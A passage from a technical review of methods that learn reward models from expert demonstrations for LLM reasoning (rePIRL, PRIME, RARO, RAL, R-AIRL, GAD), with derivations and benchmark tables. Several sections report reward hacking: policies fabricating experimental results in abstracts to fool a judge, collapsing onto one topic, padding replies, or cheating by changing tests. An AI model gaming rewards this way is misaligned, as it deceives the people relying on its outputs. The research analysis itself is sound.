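so the best policy is again $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, the formula from which DPO starts. The proposition correctly shows that a KL penalty is an entropy bonus with a modified reward. It does not derive DPO's loss, which also needs preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model, and it has no bearing on how rePIRL learns a reward.

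The proposition also treats a whole output as one action, which researchers call the bandit assumption. Wu and colleagues conclude that DPO cannot take account of multi-step reasoning. But the algebra works equally well token by token if each token's reward includes its own $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

DQO, short for direct Q-function optimisation, uses exactly this token-level version. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, designed it to train a policy on a fixed set of scored solutions, without generating new ones. A second network estimates the value $V$ of each partial solution. Training adjusts both networks until, for every token $a$ that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$,

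$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and a token has no reward of its own but takes the solution from a state with value 0.5 to a state with value 0.9. The policy should then choose that token $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as often as the reference policy does. A token that lowers the value becomes less likely, so DQO can learn from failed solutions as well as good ones, and it doesn't need them in pairs.

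Proposition 2 correctly states that DQO's objective follows from rePIRL's policy objective, since both maximise reward plus entropy. But DQO does not learn a reward and must be given the scores, so the proposition covers only the policy half of rePIRL. Wu and colleagues also write that DQO needs a reward label for every token. Ji and colleagues disagree, writing that DQO can use an outcome reward alone and that in most language-model tasks the reward arrives only with the last token.

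### Math-Shepherd and the shared loss function

Math-Shepherd defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. For each step of a solution, a "completer" model writes eight continuations. The hard label is 1 if any of them ends in the known answer and 0 otherwise, and the soft label is the fraction that do. In the problem about Ann's notebooks, suppose that after the mistaken line "20 − 12 = 6" seven continuations end at £3, while one corrects the mistake and ends at £4, the right answer. The hard label for the mistaken line is 1 and the soft label is 1/8. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels because these were simpler to implement.

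When they used this PRM for reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 28.6% to 33.0% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 31.3% when they used a learned outcome reward instead. The PRM's training data contained no expert demonstrations, since the solutions came from models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. But labelling these solutions takes a lot of computation. With ten steps per solution and eight continuations per step, each solution requires 80 further generations. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, found that collecting such labels took about 39 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model.

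According to Proposition 3, rePIRL's reward objective is equivalent to the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that separates expert solutions from rollouts. This adapts a 2016 result by Finn, Christiano and colleagues to text. But the proof assumes samples from a pool of half expert solutions and half rollouts, while the proposition's objective uses samples from the policy alone, so the equivalence holds for a slightly different method.

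The larger difference is between this classifier and Math-Shepherd's. Both use cross-entropy, but a label in Proposition 3 indicates whether the expert wrote a solution, while a label in Math-Shepherd indicates whether a step can still lead to the right answer. A sound step written by the policy is therefore a negative example for the first classifier and a positive example for the second. Classifiers unrelated to IRL, such as spam filters, also train with cross-entropy, so the shared loss does not make Math-Shepherd a special case of IRL.

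### PRIME and the log-ratio

PRIME trains its reward, the log-ratio $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi_\phi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$, to predict the verifier's output. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME updates the reward model $\pi_\phi$ in every round, using only problems whose rollouts include both right and wrong answers.

Yuan and colleagues had worked out why training on whole solutions also yields scores for their parts. Let $q_t$ be the sum of the log-ratios of the first $t$ tokens, each multiplied by $\beta$. They proved that

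$$q_t = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_1,\dots,y_t)}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

This holds because the log-ratio of a whole output is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and the probability ratios of the remaining tokens average 1 when the reference model generates them. So $q_t$ is a kind of average of the final rewards the reference model would reach from this point, and each token's reward is the change it makes to that average.

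This average gives more weight to the best outcomes. If two equally likely continuations would earn 1 and 0, the ordinary mean is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.62 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.97 with $\beta = 0.05$, the value in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. The result always lies between the mean, which matches Math-Shepherd's soft label, and the maximum, which matches its hard label. In their tests on choosing among sampled solutions, this implicit PRM beat their own version of Math-Shepherd, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to its training did not improve it further.

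In Proposition 4, Wu and colleagues state that the same log-ratio can serve as both process and outcome reward only if the outcome reward is the total of the step rewards and each step's reward equals the change in value. They call these strong assumptions. For text, however, Yuan and colleagues are right that the log-ratio form is "the only assumption". The first condition holds because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and the second holds if the value is $q_t$, so neither restricts the method. rePIRL's own derivation also makes a solution's reward the sum of its token scores.

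The second condition can fail for agents that act in an unpredictable environment, such as a website that may not load. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that the value terms then don't cancel, so the log-ratio is not an exact reward.

Wu and colleagues make the better point that PRIME only spreads the verifier's verdict over the tokens. If the verifier checks only whether the final answer is right, no token can earn credit for making the solution concise or clear. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) also cites theoretical work suggesting that implicit token rewards fit their training data as well as explicit PRMs do but often generalise poorly, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) tries to make them reflect the quality of each step more accurately. These are reasons to distrust PRIME's scores, but PRIME still requires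 no knowledge of an expert.

Proving that rePIRL's assumptions are minimal would require showing that no method can succeed with fewer. The four propositions show only that parts of the other methods share an objective or a loss function with parts of rePIRL.

### How rePIRL uses correct answers

The main algorithm of rePIRL uses the verifier's verdicts to sort the rollouts in the reward step and as the more heavily weighted part of the policy's reward. Correctness also determines which problems are in the training set and which checkpoint Wu and colleagues keep.

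rePIRL's claim holds if read narrowly, because a correctness check is not an assumption about the expert. But anyone choosing a method has to consider everything it needs, and rePIRL needs the same verifier as PRIME plus worked solutions to every training problem. The published algorithm cannot run on a task without a verifier.

The verdicts also affect the results. When Wu and colleagues ran the 3B policy without counting its correct rollouts as expert data, its mathematics average fell from 33.5 to 31.7, the same average as RLOO with the verifier's reward and no PRM. rePIRL's lead on average therefore disappears when the reward model learns from demonstrations and rollouts without this relabelling. The three runs are hard to tell apart by the number of problems solved, however, with 619 for full rePIRL, 609 without the correct rollouts and 620 for RLOO.

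Another experiment removed the outcome reward, so that the 3B policy trained on the PRM's scores alone. It reached 59.6% on MATH-500, 13.6 percentage points above the starting model. Behaviour cloning reached 52.0%, full rePIRL 62.4% and RLOO 63.6%. The PRM's scores are therefore good enough to train on, and they produced most of the gain that training with a verifier did. Wu and colleagues go further and take the result as a sign that their framework recovers the expert's hidden reward function.

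That conclusion requires a PRM that learned from the expert alone. The rePIRL paper describes a change to the policy's reward but mentions no change to the PRM's training, where the standard algorithm uses the verifier to sort the rollouts. If the sorting stayed, the policy still learned indirectly from correct answers. The paper describes no experiment that removes both uses of the verifier, so how well rePIRL works on demonstrations alone remains unknown.

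Several related methods also keep a verifier. Bou and colleagues list AIRL-S, which trains an adversarial PRM on reasoning traces filtered for correctness and adds an outcome reward. They also list VARL, which multiplies the discriminator's score by the verifier's output.

### Checking against the expert's answer

Fanconi and colleagues wanted to avoid a reward model that recognises the expert's style instead of good reasoning, so they too put some of the policy's own outputs among the positive examples. R-AIRL has no external verifier, so a rollout counts as positive if its final answer matches the expert's answer to the same prompt, and as negative if it doesn't. They also make negatives by inserting errors into the expert's traces, which spoils the reasoning but keeps the style.

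When the expert's answer is right, this comparison serves the same purpose as a verifier with an answer key. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from the experiments, the human-written solutions end with the answers used for grading. So R-AIRL needs no separate answer key, but it still gets correctness labels. The policy receives them only indirectly, through the reward model.

The two kinds of check can give different results when the expert is wrong. Suppose the expert gets 90% of problems right, and the policy gets 60% right whether or not the expert does. Then 6% of all rollouts are correct but count as failures. Any rollout that repeats one of the expert's wrong answers counts as a success, and such matches are most likely to happen by chance on multiple-choice questions.

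The comparison also works only if answers are short enough for correct ones to match. Two correct programs can differ in nearly every line, and two good essays almost certainly will. A dataset of demonstrations can therefore serve as a verifier only if its answers are short and mostly right, and a verifier for tasks with such answers was already easy to write.

### What every method still assumes

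All the methods that learn from demonstrations assume that the expert is roughly optimal, as Fanconi and colleagues state explicitly. The demonstrations cannot confirm this, because any behaviour is optimal under some reward. In practice, the methods assume that the reward that explains the expert's behaviour is the one the engineer wants. Solutions written to impress a hurried examiner might be optimal for that purpose but still teach a policy to skip awkward steps. PRIME and Math-Shepherd avoid this assumption by relying on a check of the final answer instead, so they can reward a solution whose mistakes cancel out.

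They also assume a specific link between how often the expert gives an answer and how good that answer is. In the derivation behind RARO, Cai and colleagues model the expert as the reference policy reweighted by exponentiated rewards, while rePIRL's derivation has no reference policy. The same demonstrations can therefore imply different rewards. Suppose the expert gives two answers equally often, while the reference policy gives the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. With $\beta = 1$, rePIRL's model assigns the two answers equal rewards. The model behind RARO gives the second answer $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, points more, because the expert chose it more often than the reference policy would have. R-AIRL and RAL train ordinary classifiers and don't need such a formula, but they also reward whatever the expert does more often than the policy, even if it doesn't make an answer better.

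Lastly, the demonstrations have to cover the kinds of prompts the reward model will be used on. RARO's critic can score an answer to a new prompt only if someone supplies an expert answer to compare it with. The other reward models can score answers to any prompt, but their scores may be poor on unfamiliar ones. Yuan and colleagues found that the training problems for their implicit PRM had to be relevant to the tasks they later used it for, and that more varied solutions to the same problems did not help.

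A gap in the demonstrations can also be mistaken for a preference. When Bou and colleagues asked for a research abstract without naming a field and supplied only biomedical examples, the policy learned to write biomedical abstracts. They intended this, but an engineer who just had no physics abstracts would get the same result.

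## Are the expert's final answers enough?

Most expert work is available only as a finished product. A published poem comes without its drafts, and an answer key gives "4" without the steps. rePIRL and R-AIRL can't use such data because they learn from the expert's written reasoning. The demonstrations in RARO and RAL contain only answers, so the policy, which reasons before it answers, has to find a useful way of reasoning by trial and error.

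### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Let $z$ be a reasoning trace and $y$ the final answer that follows it. SFT on bare answers trains the policy to skip the trace. If the policy is to reason first, the probability of the expert's answer is a sum over every trace that could come before it:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

This sum has far too many terms to compute. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) treats the trace as a latent variable, one that shapes the data without appearing in it. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then an average over a particular set of traces:

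$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y)}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)\right]$$

These are the traces that the policy writes when it ends at the expert's answer. Suppose 10% of the policy's traces are sound and the rest are poor, and that sound traces lead to the expert's answer 90% of the time and poor ones 10%. The policy then reaches that answer 18% of the time, 9% through sound traces and 9% through poor ones, so sound traces make up half of what the gradient reinforces but only a tenth of what the policy writes. Drawing traces from the distribution conditioned on the expert's answer is hard. The 2023 method keeps one trace for each question and makes a random update to it at every iteration.

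An approach that needs less computation samples a trace in the ordinary way and rewards it for making the expert's answer likely. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability $\pi(y\mid x,z)$ as the reward. If only one string counts as correct, the average of this reward equals the chance of passing a verifier, and the reward is less noisy because the answer isn't sampled. Training this way raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 33.3% to 46.9%. Training with a verifier model gave 47.0%. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the log-probability instead, so training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood. In the example above, the bound is −2.08 and the true value is −1.71. This method matched training with a verifier on mathematics, and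 on proofs it gave the reference texts a higher likelihood than SFT did.

The choice between probability and log-probability matters for long answers. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 50%, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-60}$, which is too small to be useful as a reward. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that plain probability rewards collapsed on long answers for this reason, while log-probabilities worked for both short and long ones. Both rewards still depend on the expert's exact words, so a trace gets no credit for leading to a different but equally good poem.

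### A reward that ignores the trace

IRL gets around the sum by learning a reward $r(x,y)$ for answers and leaving the trace out of it. With a KL penalty on the whole output, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(z,y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z,y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Because the exponential doesn't depend on $z$, summing over all traces gives the usual formula for answers alone, $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. The likelihood gradient for the reward needs only expert answers and policy answers. To get a policy answer, one samples a trace and an answer from the policy and discards the trace, so the sum over traces never has to be computed. Cai and colleagues derive RARO from this argument.

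The policy step does use the traces, because reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of the whole rollout. Traces that tend to end in well-scored answers therefore become more common. But dividing the first formula by the second shows that $\pi^*(z\mid x,y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x,y)$, so among traces that end in the same answer, the best policy keeps the reference policy's proportions. In the example, half of the traces leading to the expert's answer would still be poor even if the reward made that answer certain. A verifier that checks only final answers has the same limitation.

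### How RARO works

RARO's reward model is a critic, a language model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. In the simplest version, the critic receives one answer and decides whether it came from the expert or the policy. Cai and colleagues found this unstable. Once the policy writes nearly as well as the expert, the critic can only guess, which makes the reward noisy. They instead give the critic two answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the policy, and let it say which is the expert's or declare a tie. The rewards in the mathematics experiments are as follows.

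| The critic's verdict | Reward for the critic | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

With these numbers, the critic maximizes its expected reward by choosing an answer when it can be right more than 55% of the time and declaring a tie otherwise. When the answers are equally good, the policy then always gets 0.6 instead of 0 or 1 at random. For poetry, the critic's reward for a tie is 0.5, the same as its expected reward for guessing.

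A single model acts as both policy and critic under different prompts, and each GRPO update mixes rollouts from both roles. The weighting of the two roles in the objective varies by task, and on the harder mathematics problems the critic's part counts eight times as much as the policy's.

### RARO's results

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks with Qwen2.5 models, which they chose because these models don't produce long reasoning traces by default. Countdown asks for an expression that combines four given integers into 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. DeepMath has about 103,000 mathematics problems from many fields, and they kept only the final answers, not the worked solutions. For poetry, the expert answers are about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt to fit each one. All figures are percentages, and the poetry column shows how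 often GPT-5 preferred the policy's poem to the original.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT on answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with self-written reasoning | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Likelihood of the expert's answer as reward | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
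| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

On Countdown, RARO came within 3.3 points of training with a verifier. The policy learned to search. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, it tried twenty expressions, marking the failures "too high" or "too low", before it reached 48/(19 − (11 + 6)). The search needs many tokens. With 256 tokens for reasoning, RARO scored 33.1%, below SFT's 40.7%. It clearly overtook SFT only at 1,024 tokens, and it reached 61.3% at 4,096, twice the length used in training. SFT's score was the same at every length.

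The gap between RARO and training with the verifier is larger on DeepMath. At 7 billion parameters, RARO gained 13.3 points over the starting model and training with the verifier gained 22.0, so RARO achieved 60% of that larger gain. The share was 55% at 1.5 billion and 59% at 3 billion. Making the policy and the critic larger together raised accuracy but barely narrowed the gap.

In poetry, the 25.0% win rate is 64 wins out of 256. This is a big improvement over the baselines, but GPT-5 both wrote the prompts and judged the poems, and no human readers took part. The likelihood baseline was also weaker than it could have been. One of its two versions uses the log-probability of the expert's poem as the reward, with a floor of −10. Almost every whole poem has a log-probability below −10, so all traces get the same reward and the policy learns nothing. The other version uses the average probability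 per token and still barely improved on the starting model.

### Does RARO's critic match answers or check them?

The critic always receives the expert's answer along with the policy's, and in the mathematics tasks it is prompted to judge which of the two is correct. If a question has one right answer, a correct policy answer matches the expert's, so the critic only has to detect the match for the policy to receive a reward of 0.6. On DeepMath, RARO therefore works partly like a verifier with an answer key, even though nobody programmed the comparison.

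Matching alone would not be enough to train the policy, because when the answers differ, the critic still has to work out which one is the expert's. A critic that can't tell would do best to declare a tie, and a wrong answer would then earn the same 0.6 as a right one. This seems to have happened often. On DeepMath with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the critic ended up declaring ties about 70% of the time, while the policy solved only 41% of held-out problems. If the policy's accuracy on the training problems was similar, at least 29% of the comparisons were ties on a wrong answer. About half of all wrong answers would then have earned as much as a right one, which could explain much of the gap to the verifier.

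Countdown is different because most puzzles have several solutions, so a correct expression often looks nothing like the expert's. In a published example with 20, 45, 10 and 23, the critic does check the two expressions, calculating that one equals 24 and the other 87, but Countdown answers are easy to check.

Cai and colleagues found further evidence by using the finished critic to choose among the policy's own answers, with no expert answer to match. A knockout tournament among 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy from 54.4% to 75.0% on Countdown and from about 58% to 68.4% on DeepMath at 7 billion parameters. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model also gained from a tournament, from 44.2% to 50.8%, so some of this ability was there before training. In poetry, the win rate stayed at 25.0%.

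### How RAL works

Bou and colleagues removed the expert's answer from the reward model's input. RAL trains a separate language model, the judge, which receives the prompt and a single answer but not the trace. Without reasoning first, the judge outputs one token, A if the answer is the expert's and B if it is the policy's. The probability it gives to A is the policy's only reward. An answer in the wrong format earns 0 without going to the judge.

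The judge learns by ordinary classification, and the policy learns by GRPO with a KL penalty. Bou and colleagues chose the probability over the log-odds because training was more stable. One reason, according to *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), is that the log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a few extreme scores can dominate an update.

Because the judge is a separate model, it can be larger than the policy. It also gives graded scores, so the policy can learn even when every rollout is wrong, as it can with a PRM. On arithmetic, the judge tended to give higher scores to answers closer to the right number, and this tendency was stronger in larger judges.

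### RAL on tasks with a hidden verifier

The first three tests have exact answers, but Bou and colleagues used the verifier only to measure results. In the first, a 0.6-billion-parameter policy multiplies two four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy edits a small Python file so that an expression equals a target number. In the third, an 8-billion-parameter policy reads a molecule written in SMILES, a notation that usually leaves out hydrogen atoms, and gives its chemical formula. For ethanol, the input is CCO and the answer is C2H6O.

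| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulae |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference answers | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Verifier | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verifier multiplied by judge | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the policy | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 (4B) | 0.878 (32B) | 0.816 (32B) |

(For Countdown-Code, a readable file with a wrong expression still earns 0.2, so a score of 0.878 means that between 85% and 88% of the solutions passed.)

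With a large enough judge, RAL matched the verifier on multiplication and Countdown-Code, where its leads were within the margins of error of about 0.02 for each score. On chemical formulae, it beat the verifier by much more than those margins. Bou and colleagues suspect that this lead comes from groups of rollouts in which every answer was wrong, since the policy started from a lower accuracy on that task.

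Training length also mattered. On multiplication, the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter judges nearly matched the verifier after 2,000 steps and matched it by 3,000. On Countdown-Code, the 32-billion-parameter judge overtook the verifier by 4,000 steps, while smaller judges levelled off or got worse. RAL trained for longer than the verifier baselines, and each figure is the best score reached on the evaluation problems. Longer runs have more chances to reach a high score, so the table shows that RAL can match the verifier, but not that it does so with the same amount of training.

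SFT's results vary widely between tasks, partly because of how Bou and colleagues tested it. They switched off reasoning for the SFT models because the reference answers contain none. The SFT model for multiplication therefore had to write a seven- or eight-digit product immediately, while the models trained by other methods could use up to 2,048 tokens of working. Counting atoms needs less working, and on that task SFT, the simplest way to use the reference answers, reached 0.945, well above every form of reinforcement learning.

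RAL's judges also had help beyond the reference answers. The Countdown-Code prompt states the rules, including that the expression must use each number once and reach the target, and the multiplication prompt describes reference answers as exact products. A program shortens each Countdown-Code submission to the expression and a note on whether the policy changed the test file, which leaves few differences in style for the judge to pick up. Another program had already removed incorrect reference solutions. This help steers the judge towards correctness without revealing whether a particular answer is right. Nobody could write an equally precise prompt for judging essays.

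### Abstracts, with no verifier at all

The biomedical experiment, in which the policy learned the subject area from examples, also tested a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku received a real abstract and a generated one and had to pick the real one. Its prompt mentioned that the real abstracts were biomedical. The policy's reward from Haiku kept rising, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about Pacific oysters and microplastics. With a 14-billion-parameter judge that kept learning, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety dipped before returning to roughly its starting level. The judges also differ in other ways, since Haiku compares pairs and gives only 0 or 1. Still, a judge that keeps learning can lower the reward for abstracts about oysters once the policy writes about them every time.

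The largest experiment used about 20,000 grant abstracts from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a policy with 32 billion parameters and a judge with 235 billion. The policy had to write each abstract from the grant's title alone. Evaluators then saw the title, the real abstract and a generated one, and had to pick which abstract was generated. Picking at random would be wrong 50% of the time. The human evaluators all had or were studying for a PhD in a biomedical field. The other column shows the average for five language models.

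| Who wrote the abstract | Humans fooled | Language models fooled |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| The same policy before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |
| SFT | – | 4% |

The human evaluators could not tell RAL's abstracts from real ones, but it is less clear how much of this came from the training. RAL's abstracts fooled people 55% of the time, with a margin of error of 9 points. The untrained policy already fooled them 44% of the time, more often than any of the frontier models. If its margin is similar, the two results are too close to separate. There is much stronger evidence of a change when language models are the evaluators, as the success rate rose from at most 4% to 35%.

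Fooling an evaluator is also different from writing a good proposal. Real abstracts report preliminary results, but the policy is given only the title, so it makes them up. One of its abstracts says a kidney treatment worked better in mice than the leading drug candidate, but no such experiment took place. The reward encourages this because invented results make an abstract look real. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the policy and the judge, which would let the judge penalise claims that the results don't support.

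### Learning from a teacher's replies

A company that pays for access to a rival's model also usually gets only the final outputs. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) used such outputs to train smaller chat models, which is called distillation. They collected GPT-5-Chat's replies to 200,000 prompts. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), starts with one pass of SFT on these replies, training a discriminator at the same time, and then runs the adversarial loop for two passes.

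GAD's discriminator scores one reply at a time, as RAL's judge does, but it learns from pairs. It is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, with GPT-5-Chat's reply as the winner and the policy's as the loser. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores for the same prompt, so the scores don't have to reflect whether the prompt is easy or hard. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the average score on the main test was 48.9 with this loss and 47.9 with ordinary classification.

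These scores come from GPT-4o, which compares each reply with its own, so 50 means it judged the two equally good. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after SFT and 52.1 after GAD. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. Models trained with SFT copied more of the teacher's short phrases than those trained with GAD, but scored lower. On prompts from other sources, SFT improved the Qwen models little or not at all, while GAD improved all of them.

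Some of the gain may come from length, because a language model that grades replies may favour longer ones. On the main test, the 14-billion-parameter model's replies averaged 439 tokens after GAD training, compared with 322 before it and 329 for the teacher. But human evaluators also preferred GAD. With few exceptions, it won more than half of the comparisons with SFT and the untrained models and lost fewer than 30%.

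A frozen reward model also failed here, as it did with Haiku and the oysters. Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator on replies from the SFT model, froze it and trained the policy against it. After about 300 steps, the policy wrote replies of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept learning instead, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

The loop may be unnecessary for chat. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled each small model's replies once, before training, and then used DPO to favour the teacher's replies over them. It matched or beat the best earlier results in 15 of 16 settings and trained ten times faster than GAD. DPO did much worse in Cai and colleagues' mathematics experiment, where it left the 7-billion-parameter model below its starting accuracy. A chat reply contains everything the policy needs to learn to write, but a bare mathematical answer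 leaves out the reasoning.

### Why did RAL match the verifier when RARO did not?

The best-supported explanation is the size of the judge. Bou and colleagues changed only the judge between runs, although some runs lasted longer than others. With a judge no larger than the policy, RAL fell 8 points short of the verifier on multiplication and 14 points short on Countdown-Code. RARO's critic can't be larger than its policy because they are the same model. RARO's gaps of 3 points on Countdown and 9 on DeepMath are no worse than RAL's with a judge of equal size.

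RARO's critic can reason before it outputs a verdict, which may partly make up for its smaller size. RAL's judge has to detect a wrong product while generating a single token, and a larger model has more capacity to do that.

A larger discriminator doesn't always help. In GAD, increasing the discriminator from 3 to 7 billion parameters lowered a 3-billion-parameter policy's score from 48.9 to 47.8, and a 7-billion-parameter policy gained nothing from a 14-billion-parameter discriminator. The tasks may explain the difference. The policy's chat replies differ from the teacher's in many small ways, so a stronger discriminator can separate the two without judging quality any better. A product or a chemical formula has no style, so once the format is right, the discriminator can only detect whether the answer is correct. RAL also pauses the judge's training when the judge gets too far ahead of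 the policy, which GAD does not do.

Damani and colleagues' experiments suggest that the judge's input and training matter too. They normally multiply the discriminator's score by a verifier's verdict, but they also tested the discriminator alone, using one the same size as the policy. A policy trained this way to fix bugs in Python programs learned to make small edits like a human programmer's, but its fixes were no more likely to work. Accuracy also hardly improved on their version of Countdown-Code, where the discriminator read the full files rather than a short summary and a tenth of the demonstrations showed cheating by changing the test. RAL reached 0.718 on its version of the task with a judge that was also the size of its policy, so clean demonstrations and a shorter input may have helped it.

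Finally, the two methods were tested on different models and tasks. RAL's Qwen3 policies could already write long reasoning traces before training, while RARO's Qwen2.5 policies had to learn to do this during training. RAL's three exact tasks can all be checked with a short, fixed procedure. RARO came close to the verifier on Countdown, which is also easy to check, but fell further behind on DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem again. Bou and colleagues did not test RAL on general mathematics or compare it directly with RARO, so it is unknown whether a larger judge would close the gap on DeepMath.

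## How fine-grained can the learned reward be?

RARO and RAL score only finished answers, while rePIRL scores every token of the reasoning. Token scores can show where a solution goes wrong, but they require hundreds of judgements per solution instead of one, and each misjudged token adds noise to training. Fanconi and colleagues tested this trade-off most directly by running the same method, R-AIRL, with rewards at three levels of detail.

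### How R-AIRL scores a token

R-AIRL learns from expert traces, from rollouts sorted into positives and negatives by whether they match the expert's answer, and from corrupted copies of expert traces, used as extra negatives. In the first version of the paper, posted in October 2025 as *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration*, a program made these copies by flipping an arithmetic sign, shifting a number slightly, or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. In the problem about Ann's notebooks, "20 − 12 = 8" might become "20 + 12 = 8". An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy solved 49% of GSM8K problems with the corrupted copies in training and 31% without them.

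The reward model is a language model with a new output layer, which produces one number $\ell_t$ for each token instead of predicting the next one. Applying the sigmoid gives $D_t = \sigma(\ell_t)$, the estimated probability that the token belongs to a positive trace. The reward is the log-odds, which are just the original number:

$$r_t = \log\frac{D_t}{1-D_t} = \ell_t$$

A probability of 90% gives a reward of 2.2, 50% gives 0, and 10% gives −2.2.

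Every token gets the label of its whole trace, so a correct first line is labelled negative if the policy makes a mistake later. As in rePIRL, this negative label is offset only if the reward model matches the line to the same step in the expert's solutions. Otherwise it adds noise to the token scores.

Fanconi and colleagues compared three rewards. The sparse reward counts only the last token's score, the dense reward counts every token's score, and the interval reward counts scores at intervals along the output. In each case the policy receives one number per rollout, an average over the output.

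### Training on the three rewards

The latest experiments use three policies (Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B) and three datasets (GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and the medical questions of MedReason). R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of the nine combinations. The sparse reward was usually the best of the three rewards. In one case, a policy scored 38.4% on GSM8K with the dense reward and 85.8% with the sparse reward. The dense reward's score was also far below that of SFT, which scored between 66.6% and 76.6% on GSM8K, depending on the model.

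The sparse reward gives less detail but works better. The reward model computes it at the last token, using the whole solution, whereas a score for the tenth token has to rely on a prediction of how the solution will continue.

Averaging also dilutes mistakes. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens that each score 1, except for one wrong number that scores −5. The average is 0.97 instead of 1. If the solution's phrasing raised every token's score by 0.05, that would more than make up for the mistake. Independent errors in the token scores would mostly cancel over 200 tokens, but a bias that affects all of them would not. This could explain the failure on GSM8K, though the experiments don't isolate the cause.

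R-AIRL's advantage over SFT is also recent. In the first version, which used dense rewards and counted even correct rollouts as negatives, R-AIRL beat SFT on GSM8K with only one of four policies, Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 71% to SFT's 67%. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy, it scored 32% to SFT's 55%. Training with a verifier beat R-AIRL by 17 to 29 points.

### When the reward rises and accuracy does not

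In some of the later runs, the policy's learned reward rose while its accuracy did not change. This can easily happen when the reward model changes during training. The learned reward measures how closely the policy's tokens resemble positive ones according to the current classifier, so it rises if the policy improves, but also if the classifier gets worse or the policy picks up a pattern that the classifier scores highly.

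In the first version, the correlation between a response's average reward and its correctness was between 0.14 and 0.33 across four policies, so much of the reward could reflect such habits. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama policy, average reward had a correlation of 0.33 with correctness and 0.29 with following the required format exactly, so better formatting could have raised the reward almost as reliably as better arithmetic.

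Even a good reward can lower accuracy when it is weighted too heavily. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, estimated the value of each part of a solution by sampling continuations from it, as Math-Shepherd does. When they gave this reward a large weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% during training, even though the reward's updates still pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of the best update. The policy moved far from the starting model, and its outputs became much more random.

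Fanconi and colleagues chose which checkpoint to keep by its accuracy on validation problems. This is reasonable for an experiment, but it requires known answers. Someone training on essays would have no such answers to help decide when to stop, and the learned reward would be a poor guide.

### Choosing among sampled answers

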